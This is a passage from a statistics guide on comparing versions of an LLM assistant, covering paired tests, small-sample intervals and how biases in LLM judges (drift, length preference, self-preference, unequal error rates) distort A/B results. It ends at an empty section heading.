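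*Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) includes a table of tests for each metric. The table applies when both systems answer the same test items, which allows paired tests, whereas an A/B test has different users in each arm. The right-hand column gives the equivalent for a live test with thousands of users.

| Metric | Dror and Reichart | Live A/B test |
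|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, exact match | t-test | t-test on per-user averages |
| F1 | Bootstrap or permutation | Delta method on per-user counts |
| BLEU | Bootstrap or permutation | Bootstrap over users, if references exist |
| Perplexity | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Rarely usable |
| 95th-percentile latency | Not listed | Interval from sorted replies, or bootstrap over users |

The table's division between averages and other metrics still holds, but some of the advice around it is outdated. Dror and colleagues suggested using a normality test, such as Shapiro–Wilk, to decide whether to run the t-test. Zhu and colleagues built this check into their toolkit, which also recommends comparing medians when the data are skewed. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, still uses Shapiro–Wilk when it recommends a test. Fagerland strongly advises against choosing a test this way,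 because normality tests are too sensitive in large samples. Karch adds that checking assumptions first distorts the chosen test's error rates, and recommends choosing by the hypothesis instead. The last branch of the 2018 tree has a similar fault, since a large team that replaces a mean with ranks to save computation ends up testing a different hypothesis.

Newer guidance puts more weight on the size of a difference. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) argues for replacing significance tests with bootstrap intervals when comparing language systems. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, asks for both tests and intervals. For independent samples, the default is a Mann–Whitney test, Cliff's δ (which equals 2θ − 1), and a bootstrap interval for the difference in quality, usually a difference in means.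 In Ortin's comparison of two coding models, all the results favored the same one, which solved 11 percentage points more problems on average. Each of its 30 runs beat all 67 runs of the other model.

The parts of this default can also contradict each other. For versions A and B above, the Mann–Whitney test and a Cliff's δ of 0.2 would both favour B, but the bootstrap interval would show B's mean to be about 0.6 lower. A team using this default should choose beforehand which result will decide the launch. If it has thousands of users and chose its rating scale deliberately, it should normally use the difference in means.

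## Paired comparisons on the same prompts

In an A/B test each user gets only one version, so the two arms contain different people with different problems. A team can also compare versions offline by replay, running both on logged customer prompts. An LLM judge or another metric scores the two replies to each prompt. The scores come in pairs, and a hard prompt tends to lower both. Welch's test treats the two sets of scores as independent, so it ignores the information in the pairing.

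### What pairing gains

Suppose the support company replays 500 logged prompts through the old and new versions of its assistant, and a judge scores every reply from 0 to 1. Each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.7 across prompts, and the new version averages 0.015 higher.

The two-sample standard error is 0.2 × √(2/500), or 0.0126, which gives a t of 1.19 and a p-value of 0.24. A paired analysis subtracts the old score from the new one for each prompt and works with the 500 differences. The variance of a difference is

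0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.024

so its standard deviation is 0.155. The standard error of the average difference is 0.155/√500, or 0.0069. The paired t is therefore 2.17 and p is 0.03. The subtraction removes whatever makes a prompt easy or hard for both versions, and only their disagreements remain as noise.

The two-sample test gives a false positive on these pairs in only about one experiment in 3,000, but it also misses most real gains. If the true gain is 0.015, the paired test detects it 58% of the time and the two-sample test 8%. As a rule of thumb, the paired test needs 8σ²/δ² prompts for 80% power, where σ² is now the variance of the differences. That is about 850 prompts, whereas an A/B test with the same spread of scores would need about 2,800 users in each arm.

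Miller recommends paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. In one example, two models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and Miller says pairing reduces the variance by a third. It should be a half, since the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, compared with 1/6 for separate groups. The same error affects the sample size for detecting a 3-point difference, which Miller gives as 969 questions and which should be about 727. A correlation of one third would make 969 correct, so Miller's advice to write at least 1,000 questions is still sensible for models whose scores are less correlated.

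Randomness in the replies lowers the correlation between paired scores. Suppose again that the chance of a good answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. If two identical versions answer each prompt once, their scores have a correlation of 1/3, because two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers. Averaging four answers per prompt raises the correlation to 2/3. With 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one cuts the smallest difference a team can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

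Several prompts from one customer still form a cluster. The team can average the differences for each customer and test those averages, or apply the cluster-robust formula to the differences instead of the scores.

### Four paired tests

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. It suits numeric scores such as judge ratings, COMET or BERTScore. Like Welch's test, it needs only the average to be approximately normally distributed.

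McNemar's test is for pass/fail scores. Suppose a judge passes or fails each reply to the 500 prompts.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 295 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 145 |

The pass rate is 63% for the old version and 67% for the new one. The 440 prompts that both versions pass or both fail are no evidence about which is better. Of the other 60, the new version alone passes 40 and the old version alone passes 20. If the versions were equally good, each of these 60 prompts would be equally likely to be passed by either one, so the test statistic is (40 − 20)/√60, or 2.58, and p is 0.010. A two-proportion z-test on the same results gives 1.33 and a p-value of 0.18. The paired t-test on differences of 1, 0 and −1 gives 2.60, so with this many prompts either paired test is suitable.

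With few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the p-value exactly, treating each disagreement as a fair coin toss. *Spark-LLM-Eval* switches to this method when there are fewer than ten disagreements. The exact p-value here is 0.013. Because exact tests are conservative, some statisticians prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.010.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits ordinal ratings and scores with extreme values. It drops any zero differences, ranks the rest by absolute size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, which is not the same as an average difference of zero.

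Suppose a new version scores 0.1 higher on 70 of 100 prompts and 0.5 lower on the other 30. The table also includes the sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive and how many are negative.

| Test | Result for the new version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Worse by 0.08 on average | 0.005 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | No difference | 0.89 |
| Sign test | Better on 70 prompts of 100 | below 0.001 |

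The 30 big losses have the highest ranks, which happen to balance the ranks of the 70 small gains. The company should choose between the tests before it sees the results, by deciding whether a loss of 0.5 matters five times as much as a gain of 0.1.

The paired permutation test works for any metric, including corpus BLEU. It follows the same steps as the permutation test for an A/B test, except for the shuffle. For each prompt, the software tosses a coin and swaps the two versions' replies if it lands heads, so the pairs stay intact. If a customer contributed several prompts, the team should swap the replies to all of them together. The test needs at least six prompts or customers to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With five there are only 32 arrangements, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 0.06.

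### Win rates from side-by-side judging

Replay also allows pairwise comparison, because the judge has two replies to the same prompt. This suits open-ended replies, where a judge scoring from 1 to 5 might give both versions a 4. If the judge prefers the new version on 240 of 500 prompts, prefers the old one on 190 and calls 70 ties, the new version's win rate is 55%, counting a tie as half a win. The sign test on the wins and losses gives a z-statistic of 50/√430, or 2.41, and a p-value of 0.016.

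The win rate estimates the share of prompts on which the new version does better, which the θ of the Mann–Whitney test does not. But the win rate doesn't account for the size of each win, so the new version in the table above would have a win rate of 70% despite its lower average.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists a preference for one position among the known biases of LLM judges. Suppose a judge picks the reply it reads first in 40% of comparisons, whatever the quality, and chooses on merit in the rest. If the team always puts the new version first, it will win 70% of comparisons even if the two versions are equally good. Randomizing the order brings that back to 50%, but a true win rate of 60% would still be measured as 56%. Teams can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. The two verdicts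 then count as one observation because they concern the same replies.

### What replay cannot show

In a logged conversation, the customer was replying to the old version. If the new version asks which of two accounts the customer means, the next logged message will not answer that question. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports the same problem with scripted users. A language model checked 750 user messages against the replies before them, and a researcher reviewed the messages it flagged. In one conversation, the assistant refused to help plan a trip because of warning signs in the first message, and the script later had the user ask for help with the same trip again.

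Agents that use tools are also harder to compare, because a logged search result is only useful if the new version runs the same search. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study that traces where the content of an agent's replies comes from, keeps its replays consistent by generating up to eight versions of each tool call and using the first that matches the record. For ordinary replies, it generates four and uses the one closest to the original. This selection is reasonable for tracing sources, but it would ruin a comparison of two assistants because it discards replies in which the new one behaves differently.

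The safest approach is to replay only one reply per conversation. The team cuts the log at a customer's message, gives both versions everything up to that point, and scores the next reply. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a fixed set of 4,832 such cases. An LLM judge reads each full conversation and finds the message where a weak assistant and a strong one would be most likely to differ. This design does not measure the effects of the new version's own earlier mistakes, because the old version wrote the earlier replies.

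A simulated user can continue the conversation after the cut. Li, Nath and colleagues simulated up to eight further turns but left them out of their main analysis because a simulator may not behave like real users.

Replay also cannot measure whether customers would come back with the same problem, cancel their subscription or lose patience with a slower reply, because the customers in the log never see the new version's replies. The log contains only the questions that customers asked the old version. If they had learned that it could not handle refunds, few of the logged prompts will be about refunds.

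Replay is still useful for choosing what to test live, since experiments are slow: at Meta, each one takes seven days to produce a result. The team there scored candidates' replies with a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then converted the scores into predicted changes in engagement. It held the conversion fixed and checked it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. None of the significant predictions had the wrong direction, compared with 31 when the team used the classifier's raw scores. The predictions agreed less well with the experiments when both versions used models of similar capability, as when a team changes only the prompt. The researchers use the method to rank candidates and still base launches on randomized experiments.

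*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, follows the same order. Candidate agents first go through simulated conversations, which check whether they take the required steps, and then a judge inspects every decision in the saved transcripts. A version that passes serves part of the live traffic alongside the old one, and the company compares user satisfaction with the two versions over the same period.

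### Test sets with fewer than 100 prompts

Live experiments have thousands of users, but replay sets are often small because someone has to choose or label each case. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against intervals based on the central limit theorem when a set has fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 pass/fail test sets of 3 to 100 questions, drawing the model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100%. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

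The usual interval fails most clearly when a model answers all 20 questions correctly, because it then has no width, as with a count of zero harmful outputs. The Wilson interval instead uses the variance implied by each candidate accuracy, and here it runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand, which here runs from 84% to 99.9%.

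The bootstrap has the same fault, since resampling 20 correct answers can only produce 20 correct answers. It can also fail for paired comparisons. Suppose the new version alone passes 8% of prompts and the old version alone passes 2%, a true gap of 6 points. In about 12% of sets of 20 prompts, the two versions will agree on every prompt, and the bootstrap interval for the difference will contain only zero.

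Arawjo ran similar simulations for evalstats, an open-source Python package that automatically selects intervals and tests. The table shows how often 95% intervals for a paired difference contained the true value, averaged over many simulated score distributions. BCa is a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness. The Bonett–Price interval uses a normal approximation after adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction.

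| Scores and method | 15 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, percentile bootstrap | 63% | 83% | 89% |
| Pass/fail, BCa bootstrap | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| Pass/fail, Bonett–Price | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5, percentile bootstrap | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Ratings from 1 to 5, paired t | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Continuous scores, percentile bootstrap | 92% | 94% | 95% |
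| Continuous scores, paired t | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The table supports this most clearly for pass/fail scores, where the simulations included very lopsided disagreements. On real benchmark results, percentile bootstrap intervals had 83% coverage with 15 items and 95% with 80. For ratings and continuous scores, coverage falls only slightly short beyond 50 prompts. *Spark-LLM-Eval* states that BCa intervals cover better than percentile ones, but for paired pass/fail scores BCa intervals did worse at every size.

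In a demonstration with real data, Arawjo had a small model classify 120 support tickets with eight different prompts and treated the results on all 120 as the truth. Repeatedly drawing 20 tickets at random then showed what a small test would have found:

- Choosing the prompt with the highest score gave a suboptimal one 43% of the time.
- The percentile bootstrap's intervals contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws, and the BCa intervals in 82%. The target was 95%.
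- The BCa intervals separated prompts that were truly tied 12% of the time, when 5% would be correct.

Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so Arawjo also widened the intervals with the Šidák correction, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni's. At least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals still missed its true difference in about 90% of draws, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price intervals. However, the Bonett–Price intervals have low power on small samples. They ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets.

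Comparing error bars by eye can't replace an interval on the difference. In the same demonstration, bars of one standard error separated in only 0.1% of draws. In the 500-prompt example, each version's 95% interval is its average plus or minus 0.0175. The averages would have to be 0.035 apart for the intervals to stop overlapping, and the paired t-statistic would then be 5.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend declaring a winner only when the models' intervals do not overlap. Their method runs each model many times on a small set, such as 30 maths problems, and estimates its chance of success on each problem. To compare two models, they add the two variances, as a two-sample test does. That is correct for their purpose, because the problems are fixed and the two models' random attempts are independent, but the result applies only to those problems. A company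 that replays a sample of prompts to predict performance on future ones also has to account for which prompts it sampled, so it needs the paired differences.

### Choosing a method by data type

These are Arawjo's recommendations for 15 to 100 items. Below 15, evalstats reports no statistics at all.

| Scores | Interval for one version | Interval for the paired difference | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
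| Pass/fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian, with a weak prior | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The logit-t interval is a t-interval calculated on a transformed scale, which keeps it within the bounds of the original scale. All these methods assume the scores are correct, so scores from an LLM judge need a further correction based on human labels.

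Miller recommends ordinary standard errors throughout, but for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works with thousands of items. They decline to name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the data, and prefer methods that work at any size. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary extra work for simple averages over a large set, whereas Arawjo objects that its intervals are wrong in a small one.

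For paired pass/fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that estimates the correlation between the models along with their accuracies. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian interval's coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, compared with 92% for the Bonett–Price interval, and deteriorated beyond about 125 items. The Bonett–Price interval is also simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. For the 500 prompts in the McNemar example, its range for the gain is 0.9 to 7.0 points.

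The choice of Wilcoxon for numeric scores is less convincing. Arawjo prefers it because it is slightly cautious in small samples, assumes no particular distribution and is familiar to researchers. But in the simulations, the paired t-test's false positive rate was 4.9% for continuous scores and 4.7% for ratings, and its power was marginally higher than Wilcoxon's for both. Arawjo created the null cases on real data by randomly swapping the two systems' scores. This makes the differences symmetric, so these cases could not reveal Wilcoxon's weakness in the example with 70 small gains and 30 large losses. In that example, evalstats would report a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.89 alongside an interval for the average difference that excludes zero. A company that bases launch decisions on average scores should use the paired t-test for numeric scores, even with only 15 prompts.

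## Errors in model-based metrics

The tests described so far assume that every score is correct. That is reasonable for the contact log, which records whether a customer came back, but an LLM judge's scores can be wrong in three ways. Random noise makes the judge score the same reply differently from one run to the next. Drift moves all the judge's scores up or down between days or versions. Systematic bias makes the judge consistently score certain kinds of reply too high or too low.

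Take the correct score to be the one a careful expert would give. Then

difference in judge scores = true difference + (average error in treatment − average error in control)

The t-test compares the judge's average scores in the two arms. If the judge's average error is the same in both arms, it cancels, however large it is, so a judge that adds half a point to every reply's score doesn't bias the estimated difference. If the average errors differ, the estimate is biased by that difference. Adding users doesn't reduce this bias, and it makes the bias more likely to produce a statistically significant result.

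### Random noise

Suppose expert scores from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 that does not depend on which version wrote the reply. The variance of the scores then rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625. As with random replies, Welch's formula already accounts for this noise, so the false positive rate stays at 5%, but the company needs 56% more users to detect the same effect. If the judge scores every reply four times and the company averages the scores, the increase falls to 14%.

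Airbnb advises against taking a majority vote over repeated judgments, because voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, and that verdict may be wrong. For example, if a judge marks a correct reply wrong 80% of the time, a majority of five votes will mark it wrong 94% of the time. Airbnb does use repeated scoring to find replies the judge is unsure about, such as one whose scores range from 0.45 to 0.88 over five runs. Scoring everything repeatedly would cost too much.

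### Drift between runs

Airbnb measured how much its evaluation results vary when the inputs stay the same. When a language model wrote the reference answers, about three-quarters of them were worded differently on another run. A judge that compares replies with the references may then score the replies differently, even if the references mean the same thing. The same judge's scores also varied by about 1% between runs on the same data set, while the company was looking for improvements of only 1% to 3%.

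Random noise can explain a change of that size only in a small data set. If a judge reverses a random 10% of its verdicts between runs, the pass rate will typically move by about 1 point on 1,000 replies but only 0.3 points on 10,000. If the pass rate on a large set moves by a whole point, something has shifted the judge's scores overall, and scoring more replies will not correct the shift.

This matters most when a team scores the arms on different days. Suppose the judge grades the control conversations on Monday and the treatment conversations on Tuesday, and becomes 1 percentage point more lenient overnight. With 10,000 users per arm and a pass rate near 60%, the standard error is 0.69 points, so the t-test will find a significant difference between two identical versions in about 30% of experiments. With 100,000 users per arm, that rises to more than 99%. The team cannot use these data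 to separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the day. Teams make the same mistake when they score a new version today and compare it with control scores saved last month.

The solution is to score both arms over the same period, with the same judge version and in random order, so that any drift affects both equally. If the judge needs reference answers, both arms should use the same ones.

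Airbnb's own remedy is to store results instead of regenerating them. It saves each reference under the identifier of the input and the settings that produced it, and each judge score under the input, the system's output, the judge's configuration and the metric. When the same combination comes up again, the software returns the stored score, so two candidate systems that give the same answer get the same score. This also saves a lot of work, because more than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical text. A job that fails at example 8,000 can also resume from there.

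A cache makes scores repeatable, but it doesn't correct wrong scores and can hide drift. If the judge's provider changes the model without changing its name, the configuration looks the same, so the cache keeps returning old scores for old replies while the changed judge scores the new ones. Most of the control's replies may then have scores from the old judge and most of the treatment's from the new one, which is the Monday and Tuesday problem again. A team can check for this by regularly rescoring a fixed set of saved replies with the cache switched off. If their average score has changed, the team should discard the stored scores and rescore both arms.

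### Equal errors shrink the effect

For a pass/fail judge, the effect of errors can be worked out exactly. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good responses that it passes. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad responses that it fails. Suppose that a share p of an arm's conversations really solved the customer's problem. The judge passes Se × p of all conversations correctly. It also passes some of the unsolved ones by mistake, a share of (1 − Sp)(1 − p). Adding these and rearranging gives

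judge's pass rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

If Se and Sp are the same in both arms, the term 1 − Sp cancels when the company subtracts one arm's pass rate from the other's:

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0 and it can't detect any difference. If J is positive, the observed difference has the right sign on average. If the versions are equally good, the observed difference is zero on average, so the t-test's false positive rate is still 5%.

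*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses a support assistant as its running example, with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. In the support company's trial, where the true rates are 63% and 65%, this judge would pass 58.55% of control conversations and 60.25% of treatment conversations, reducing the true gain of 2.0 points to a measured gain of 1.7. With 10,000 users per arm, the expected t falls from 2.95 to 2.45 and power falls from 84% to 69%. The company would need about 13,300 users per arm for 80% power, instead of 9,200.

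With a much worse judge, whose sensitivity is 0.75 and specificity is 0.70, the test would need about 48,000 users per arm. The t-test would still be valid, provided the judge had the same error rates on both versions.

### Unequal errors can reverse it

Now suppose the new prompt makes the assistant write shorter replies, and the judge sometimes fails a correct short reply because it looks incomplete. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.90 for control but only 0.87 for treatment. The table shows each arm's conversations as a percentage of the total.

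| | Control | Treatment, sensitivity 0.90 | Treatment, sensitivity 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really solved | 63.00 | 65.00 | 65.00 |
| Solved, and the judge passes it | 56.70 | 58.50 | 56.55 |
| Not solved, but the judge passes it | 1.85 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55 | 60.25 | 58.30 |
| Difference from control | | +1.70 | −0.25 |

The real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Schultzberg shows that unequal errors add a bias term to the shrunken effect. With T for treatment and C for control,

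observed difference = J_C × true difference + (Se_T − Se_C) × p_T − (Sp_T − Sp_C) × (1 − p_T)

In the example, the effect contributes 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70 points and the bias contributes −0.03 × 65 = −1.95 points, for a total of −0.25. A drop in sensitivity of about 2.6 points would cancel the gain. If the true gain were half a point, a drop of about 0.65 points would cancel it.

The result of the t-test then depends on how many users the company has:

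| Users per arm | Expected t, true outcomes | Expected t, judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.95 | −0.36 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | −1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 | −3.6 |

With 10,000 users per arm, the company would probably see no significant difference and drop a good prompt. With a million per arm, p is about 0.0003 and the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to −0.11 points. The result is highly significant but has the wrong sign, even though the t-test correctly measured the difference in the judge's verdicts. If the two prompts were equally good at 63%, the same drop in the judge's sensitivity would make the new one look significantly worse in 77% of experiments with 10,000 users per arm, rather than 2.5%.

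A difference in the judge's specificity between versions can create a false gain. If both versions solve 63% of problems, but the new prompt makes wrong answers sound more confident and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the treatment's pass rate rises by 1.85 points.

Error rates can differ between the arms even when the judge scores identical replies identically. Suppose the extra 2 points of solved problems are all difficult billing cases, and the judge recognises only 60% of correct answers to those. The observed gain is then 1.1 points instead of 1.7. The sign is still right, but the observed gain would have been larger if the new prompt had solved the same number of extra easy cases instead.

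If a company knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between the arms, an observed loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The company needs human labels from both arms to narrow this range. Schultzberg notes that the analysis applies equally to live A/B tests and offline test sets, because the bias comes from how the judge behaves.

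Real judges can reverse a result by much more than this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's grades put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3) and Gemma 4 31B's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers, hardly better than chance, and 0.38 for Qwen's.

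The same judges did better on maths, where Gemma 3's true lead was only 0.3 points. Both still found Qwen significantly ahead, by 4.6 and 3.8 points. A team checking J could easily have missed the problem, because the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant for either judge.

Airbnb argues that a difference is not worth shipping if it passes a t-test but reverses with another judge. That rule would catch some bad results, but it can miss others. Here, two judges from different companies agreed with each other and were both wrong.

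### Preferences for length and for the judge's own writing

Length is the best-known reason for errors to differ between arms, since a new prompt or model often changes how much the assistant writes. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians and then judge all the answers. An answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was between 0.68 and 1.23 points.

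Longer medical answers may be better, so this may not all be bias. But even a small bias could mislead a t-test. If the relationship held for the support assistant, a prompt that cut replies by a quarter would lower the average score by about 0.24 points. Suppose nine tenths of that drop reflected a real loss of quality and only 0.024 points were bias. With a standard deviation of 1.1 and 10,000 users per arm, that bias is about 1.6 standard errors. If two versions were equally good and differed only by this bias, the test would wrongly find a difference about 35% of the time.

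Comparing judges with people helps to separate length from quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response 11.3 points more often than human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more often. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, preferred it about 2 points less often than the annotators did. When the annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a judge's length preference may be negligible in one market and large in another.

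Other judges do not reward length for its own sake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler that did not improve them. Claude slightly favored the unpadded versions, with a bias of −0.12 on a measure where positive values indicate a preference for padding. When the longer answer really was more complete, Claude picked it 96% of the time. Because judges differ, a team has to test its own. This takes little work: the team can pad a few hundred saved replies with filler and score them again to see whether the scores rise.

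Judges also tend to favour answers written by their own model, which matters when the arms use models from different companies. Since a judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own model's answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and the order was random. All eight favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of 8, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

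Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. In the simulated conversations, the preference was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. A blinded review by physicians is not yet complete, so these figures measure how far each judge departs from the other judges, who may share some biases, rather than from experts.

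The effect on scores is less clear than the effect on ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It is probably a strict judge in general. Strictness lowers both arms' scores equally and cancels in an A/B test, so ranks are a better guide to the risk of a judge favouring its own answers. If the control uses an OpenAI model and the treatment an Anthropic one, a judge from either company is a poor choice. A third company's model is safer, but it can still favour one of them for other reasons, as the two judges of the biology answers did.

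### Why high agreement does not protect

Teams usually validate a judge by having people score a sample of the same replies and calculating an agreement statistic. A common one is Cohen's κ, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For ratings, the quadratic-weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. By convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are called "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect".

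The judge that reversed the support company's result would pass this check. Its labels are correct for 91% of conversations across both arms, and its κ is 0.81. Detecting the drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87 with 80% power would require about 2,800 labelled conversations per arm, and most validation samples are much smaller.

High agreement between a judge and humans can come with a higher risk of false positives. Arawjo simulated judges with different amounts of noise, some biased toward one of the groups, and tested groups with no true difference. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate of uncorrected scores was highest at a quadratic-weighted κ of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and humans.

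If the judge scores one arm too high by a constant amount, reducing the judge's noise shrinks the standard error without changing the difference between the arms, so t grows. The table shows this for two equally good versions with 1,000 users each. Expert scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.1 to every treatment score.

| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with experts | False positive rate |
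|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 52% |
| 0 | above 0.99 | 61% |

A bias of 0.1 barely affects the correlation because it is small compared with the differences between replies, but the t-test detects it because averaging over 1,000 users removes most of those differences. For whole-number ratings, the problem disappears when agreement is nearly perfect, probably because of rounding. A judge with no noise and a bias of less than half a point would round every score back to the correct rating.

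For pass/fail scores, a higher κ does lower the false positive rate, as people expect. But in Arawjo's wider set of simulations, a κ of 0.81 still came with a false positive rate of about 37%.

Welch's test on uncorrected scores had an average false positive rate of 15.3% across the simulated cases and 57.1% on real judge scores. The comparison on real scores was deliberately harsh because it used the same items in both groups but a different judge for each, so only the judges differed. The 57.1% figure therefore shows the risk of changing judges between arms, not the false positive rate to expect when one judge scores both.

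A judge that seems reliable can also be biased enough to hide a real gain. Arawjo simulated an assistant that gives feedback on practice interviews and a new prompt that makes its writing plainer and shorter. The new version was actually 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge favored longer feedback by just enough to cancel the gain. On 60 practice sessions, the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower, an apparent tie. Its agreement with 15 human labels per version was 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.

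### A false finding from 860 essays

Arawjo also shows the problem with real essays and real judges, through the story of a careful researcher. US students learning English wrote the 860 essays on four topics: being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes. Two trained raters had scored every essay. The average score for each topic was between 3.06 and 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the differences between topics were not statistically significant.

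The researcher in the story wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic but doesn't have these ratings. Six language models from six companies grade each essay, and the researcher averages their scores. The models' instructions include examples from essays on other topics, scored by human experts. As a check, two people score 30 random essays per topic without knowing the topic. The quadratic-weighted κ between their averaged scores and the models' is 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement.

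The researcher then runs a Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends the Mann–Whitney test to more than two groups, on the judges' scores for all 860 essays, and the result is highly significant. Using Mann–Whitney tests with Holm's correction, the researcher finds differences in three of the six pairs of topics. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

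| Scores analysed | p-value for a difference between topics |
|---|---|
| Average of six judges | 0.00019 |
| Trained human raters | 0.47 |
| Judges, corrected with 30 human scores per topic | 0.31 |

The significant result came from the judges, which on average scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the trained raters did and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. Using six judges didn't prevent this, because averaging reduces noise that differs between judges but not any bias they share. As in the simulations, less noise makes the remaining bias easier to detect.

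The κ of 0.66 was typical, since the median κ was 0.63 when Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times. The uncorrected test gives the same false result whichever essays people score, because it doesn't use their scores. The corrected test, which uses those scores to estimate and remove the judges' bias, was significant in 15 of the 300 draws (5.0%).

The six judges were small models released in 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might have made smaller errors. But in an experiment with thousands of users, the result can become statistically significant if the judge's average error differs by only a few hundredths of a point between the two systems. The self-preference of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models' errors can still differ that much.

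## Correcting judge scores with human labels

If people label a sample of the replies the judge scored, the company can estimate the judge's average error and remove it. In the support trial, the judge's sensitivity was 0.90 for control and 0.87 for treatment, which turned a real gain of 2.0 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. Both standard corrections recover the gain, provided the company labels conversations from both arms. The corrected estimate has a larger standard error because the company estimates the judge's errors from a sample.

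### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

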